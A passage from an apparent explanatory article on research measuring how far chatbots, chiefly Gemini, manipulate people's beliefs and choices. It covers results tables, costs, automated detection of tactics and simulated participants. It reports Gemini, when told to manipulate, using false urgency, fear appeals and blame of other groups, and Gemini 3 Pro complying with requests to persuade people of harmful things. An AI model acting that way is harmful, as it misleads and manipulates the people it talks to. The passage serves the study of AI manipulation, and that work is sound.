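| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83 | 2.10 |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53 | 4.76 |
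| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05 | 3.44 |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73 | 1.04 |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79 | 1.42 |

The shares who changed were 49 and 17 per cent, so people were nearly three times as likely to change, even though the odds ratio was 4.76. In policy and finance, all the differences from the cards were statistically significant. In health, the manipulative chatbot flipped the beliefs of significantly more people than the cards did, while the chatbot with only a goal strengthened the beliefs of significantly fewer.

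The finance experiment had 1,020 people in the cards group and about 1,145 in each chatbot group. Equal random assignment would produce a gap this large only about once in 100 times, so more people may have dropped out of the cards group. Dropout can't explain the result, because even if 125 more people had dropped out of that group and all of them had changed their minds, the rates for the cards would still have been only about 25 and 43 per cent.

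### Petitions, bonuses and pills

Participants also faced choices that seemed to have consequences. They could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, or trade part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They could also ask to speak to a financial or health adviser. The researchers had invented all the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and they explained this in a debriefing with a compulsory quiz.

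Gemini changed these choices less than it changed ratings. With the manipulative chatbot, 40 per cent signed a petition that matched its goal, compared with 34 per cent after the cards (odds ratio 1.34), and 62 per cent staked their bonus, compared with 52 per cent (1.52). The chatbot with only a goal had similar effects on both (1.25 and 1.38). Donations, requests for advice and supplement trials did not differ significantly. The investment result is ambiguous because people staked the bonus on their own final plan, whichever fund it favoured, so a conversation that only made them more confident would have had the same effect as one that changed which fund they preferred.

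As in the political experiments above, a changed opinion doesn't show that anyone believed something false. Someone can reasonably prefer a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy to a slow one that doesn't. The finance question was the closest to a factual one because it asked which split would earn the most over five years, but it used fictional funds and had no right answer.

The health study could have tested beliefs by adding one question. Before the conversation, everyone who chose sleep as their topic read that 30 per cent of users of the fast tablet feel groggy the next morning. The researchers could have asked participants for that percentage afterwards. If people whose chatbot recommended the tablet answered 15 per cent and people who saw cards answered 28 per cent, Gemini would have left a false impression, regardless of participants' preferences.

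### Differences between subjects and countries

In DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says that the AI was least effective on health. That is true compared with the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews by earlier users, whereas the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. When the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, it strengthened a larger share of views in health (59 per cent) than in finance (49 per cent), yet the odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance.

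The chatbot may also have been weaker on health. On a five-point scale, people rated the knowledge of the chatbot given only a goal at 2.78 in health, 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health made it repetitive and less engaging. To tell whether the chatbot was weak or the cards were strong, researchers would need another group that received no persuasion.

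The countries also differed. Participants in India gave significantly different results from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to sign, donate or seek advice in policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often. The UK and the US differed from each other in five of 12 comparisons. (The text of the paper counts 14, but three subjects and four outcomes allow only 12.)

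These tests combined all three groups in each country, including the people who saw cards. They show that people in India responded differently to the whole procedure, but not that Gemini had a different effect on them. The policies and funds also varied by country, so an Indian participant might consider farm subsidies while a British one considered a high-speed railway.

Even with 10,101 people, the study was too small to reliably detect anything but large differences between countries in the AI's effect. Each combination of subject, country and group had about 374 people, and each belief measure applied to about half of them. For a single subject, Gemini's advantage over the cards had to differ by about 20 percentage points between two countries for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

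### What it costs to ask people

We can roughly estimate the payments to participants. Assume that a session lasted half an hour, that pay was $10.82 an hour, as in an earlier online experiment, and that everyone also received a $3 bonus:

10,101 × (0.5 × $10.82 + $3) ≈ $85,000

That is $8.41 a person, before any fee to the recruitment platform. The true figure may be lower, because bonuses were smaller in India and turning over cards probably takes less time than having a conversation.

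Testing a second model could reuse the cards group but would need about 6,800 more people for the new conversations and cost about $57,000. Testing five models in ten countries would take about 124,000 people and $1.05 million, and would still cover only three subjects. Each new language also requires new materials. For the policy studies alone, the researchers wrote 12 short arguments on each of nine questions.

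Detecting smaller effects raises the cost of a study fastest, because halving the difference quadruples the number of participants needed. The next table compares two groups in one country on one subject. It assumes that about half of people change their minds, that each measure applies to half of the participants and that the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

| Difference to detect | Participants needed | Payments |
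|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1,600 | $13,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 6,300 | $53,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 39,000 | $330,000 |

The headline experiment showed that more participants can't make up for too few texts or topics, so a larger test also needs more material, which has to be fact-checked. Paying an expert $60 an hour to spend 15 minutes fact-checking each of the 6,800 conversations would cost about $102,000, more than paying the participants. Checking a random sample would cost far less but would miss rare falsehoods.

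More funding wouldn't remove some of the study's limits. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing real harm would be indefensible, so they kept the stakes low. An internal DeepMind committee, chaired by independent academics, supervised the research. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it. DeepMind has published the materials, which should save other researchers some preparation.

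Time may limit replication more than money does. Google planned to shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026, according to *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on its developer forum. DeepMind announced the study on 26 March. According to Google's *Gemini deprecations* page, a model is completely turned off at shutdown, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it. By September, Google was releasing Gemini 3.8 models.

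A company that wants results before a release may have to settle for a smaller test. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 people in the UK, which found no significant difference in influence between Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Only 421 of the participants talked with a chatbot. If they were split evenly between the two models, the difference had to be about 14 percentage points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and larger for measures that apply to half the participants. The new model could therefore have been noticeably more persuasive without the test detecting it.

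### Counting manipulative tactics

Having software read transcripts costs far less than having researchers question people. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every reply from the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency, appeals to fear and unfairly blaming another group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8 per cent when Gemini was given only a goal. Yet the two versions influenced people about equally. The researchers conclude that the frequency of manipulation doesn't consistently predict its success.

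The evidence for this is weaker than the large gap in tactics suggests. On policy, the manipulative version flipped about 4 percentage points more people, with a margin of error of about 6, so the true difference could be as large as 10 points. In health, instructions to manipulate raised the share who flipped from 41 to 55 per cent. But the researchers counted tactics only in policy, where they had checked the software's accuracy, and a count in health might have shown a closer connection.

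People were less likely to change their minds when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. This doesn't show that guilt backfires, because Gemini may have used it when someone was already resisting.

The software was correct on 95 per cent of clear examples but only 57 per cent of difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult ones, its agreement with experts was barely better than chance, at 0.15 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. Ordinary people agreed with the experts even less (−0.05).

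*The Hidden Puppet Master* also found that signs of manipulation are weak predictors of belief change. The study applied nine scores from earlier detection systems to conversations between 1,035 people and GPT-4o. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was 0.14.

The researchers then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error was 20 to 22 points out of 100, while guessing the average change for everyone would have given an error of about 22. Telling the models about people's personalities and backgrounds didn't consistently help. Part of the correlation may come from the first rating alone, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to rise.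 Stronger models now exist, but they would have to do considerably better than this to replace asking people directly.

Automated tests are more useful for finding out what a model will attempt. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a post by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports such a test on models released over the previous six months. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade anyone of clearly harmful things, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The test needs no participants, so researchers can repeat it with each new release, but it doesn't measure whether anyone would be persuaded.

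### Simulated participants

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to simulate people with high or low expertise and high or low resistance to advice, and had these simulated people discuss policy with Gemini. Manipulative tactics appeared in 64.5 per cent of Gemini's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 22.3 per cent when it was given only a goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people, though the simulations ranked the two versions correctly. The researchers attribute the higher rates to differences in how real and simulated people talk. They also note that the simulations allowed harsher instructions than they could ethically use with real people, which may explain some of the gap.

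Simulated people can be good predictors of the direction of an experiment's effects. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), Zhu, Hu and colleagues simulated three foreign-policy experiments. The simulations got the direction of the effects right but could get their size wrong, so Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose which treatments to test on people.

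Simulations can get the size of an effect very wrong. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) simulated two field trials that encouraged Covid-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. In Sweden, a payment raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the people used for comparison. Four models trained on related trials and surveys estimated the effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Training the models on a pilot sample from the trial itself brought the estimates closer, but the models mostly reproduced the pilot's results, including its chance errors. The study measured behaviour rather than belief and did not use the strongest models available, but a belief test faces the same risk when its topic is unlike anything in the training data.

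### Testing some people and scoring the rest

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives an example of the savings from combining people and models. Asking 1,000 people in each of two groups at $8 a person costs $16,000. Asking 500 people in total, using their answers to correct a model and then collecting 3,246 model responses costs about $4,006, of which $6.49 is for the model responses.

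The example assumes that the model's remaining error is 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the effect to detect is 0.05. Five hundred people are too few to confirm this assumption if the model might make different errors for the two groups. With 250 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.25 in the gap between human and model answers, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.044, almost as large as the effect.

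A safer method uses people's answers to correct the estimate directly. Suppose researchers want to know how much false belief a chatbot's 10,000 answers about supplements create on average. Software predicts the effect of every answer, and the researchers test readers on a random 200:

Estimate = mean prediction for all answers + mean of (measured effect − prediction) for the tested answers

If the software predicts a rise of 4 points for all 10,000 answers and 3.5 for the tested ones, but readers' belief in the tested ones rises by 6, the predictions for the tested answers were 2.5 points too low. Adding 2.5 to 4 gives an estimate of 6.5 points. This is a little higher than the 6 points measured in readers because the tested answers happened to have slightly lower predictions than the rest. Poor predictions do little harm to the estimate, because the measurements from readers are used to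 correct them.

Poor predictions don't help much either. If predictions correlate at r with the measured effects, and far more answers have predictions than are tested with readers, the best version of this method makes testing n answers as informative as testing n / (1 − r²) without predictions. With a correlation of 0.46, the highest in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, testing 200 answers would be as informative as testing about 254 without predictions. With a correlation of 0.14, it would be as informative as testing 204.

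Simple statistics may work as well as a model's predictions. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) points out that ordinary regression adjustment is a special case of such methods. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues found that model predictions improved precision as much as adding up to 15 per cent more participants, or about 250 people. A regression on four questions about vaccines came within three percentage points of that gain. In a belief test, adjusting for a first rating can improve precision far more, so a model's predictions are useful only if they improve it further.

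The method also saves little when the texts are conversations with real people. Researchers have to pay for each conversation before they have a transcript to score, and one more rating takes only seconds. The method suits fixed answers better, because a chatbot can produce thousands of them at almost no cost.

Software can also help researchers decide which answers to test. Suppose it flags 500 of the 10,000 answers as misleading. The researchers test 100 flagged answers and 100 others, and find that false belief rises by 12 points after the flagged ones and by 2 after the rest. The average for all answers is:

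0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.5 points

The answers that the software passed account for 1.9 of the 2.5 points because there are so many of them, so testing only the flagged answers would have missed about three-quarters of the harm.

To compare models, researchers must make these corrections separately for each one, since software may score one model's style more leniently than another's. They could then score every new release automatically and test people at regular intervals, or sooner if the scores jump. Each round of human testing should include a model from the previous round, so that a change in the participants doesn't look like a change in the models. A model with downloadable weights is best for this, because its developer can't withdraw it.
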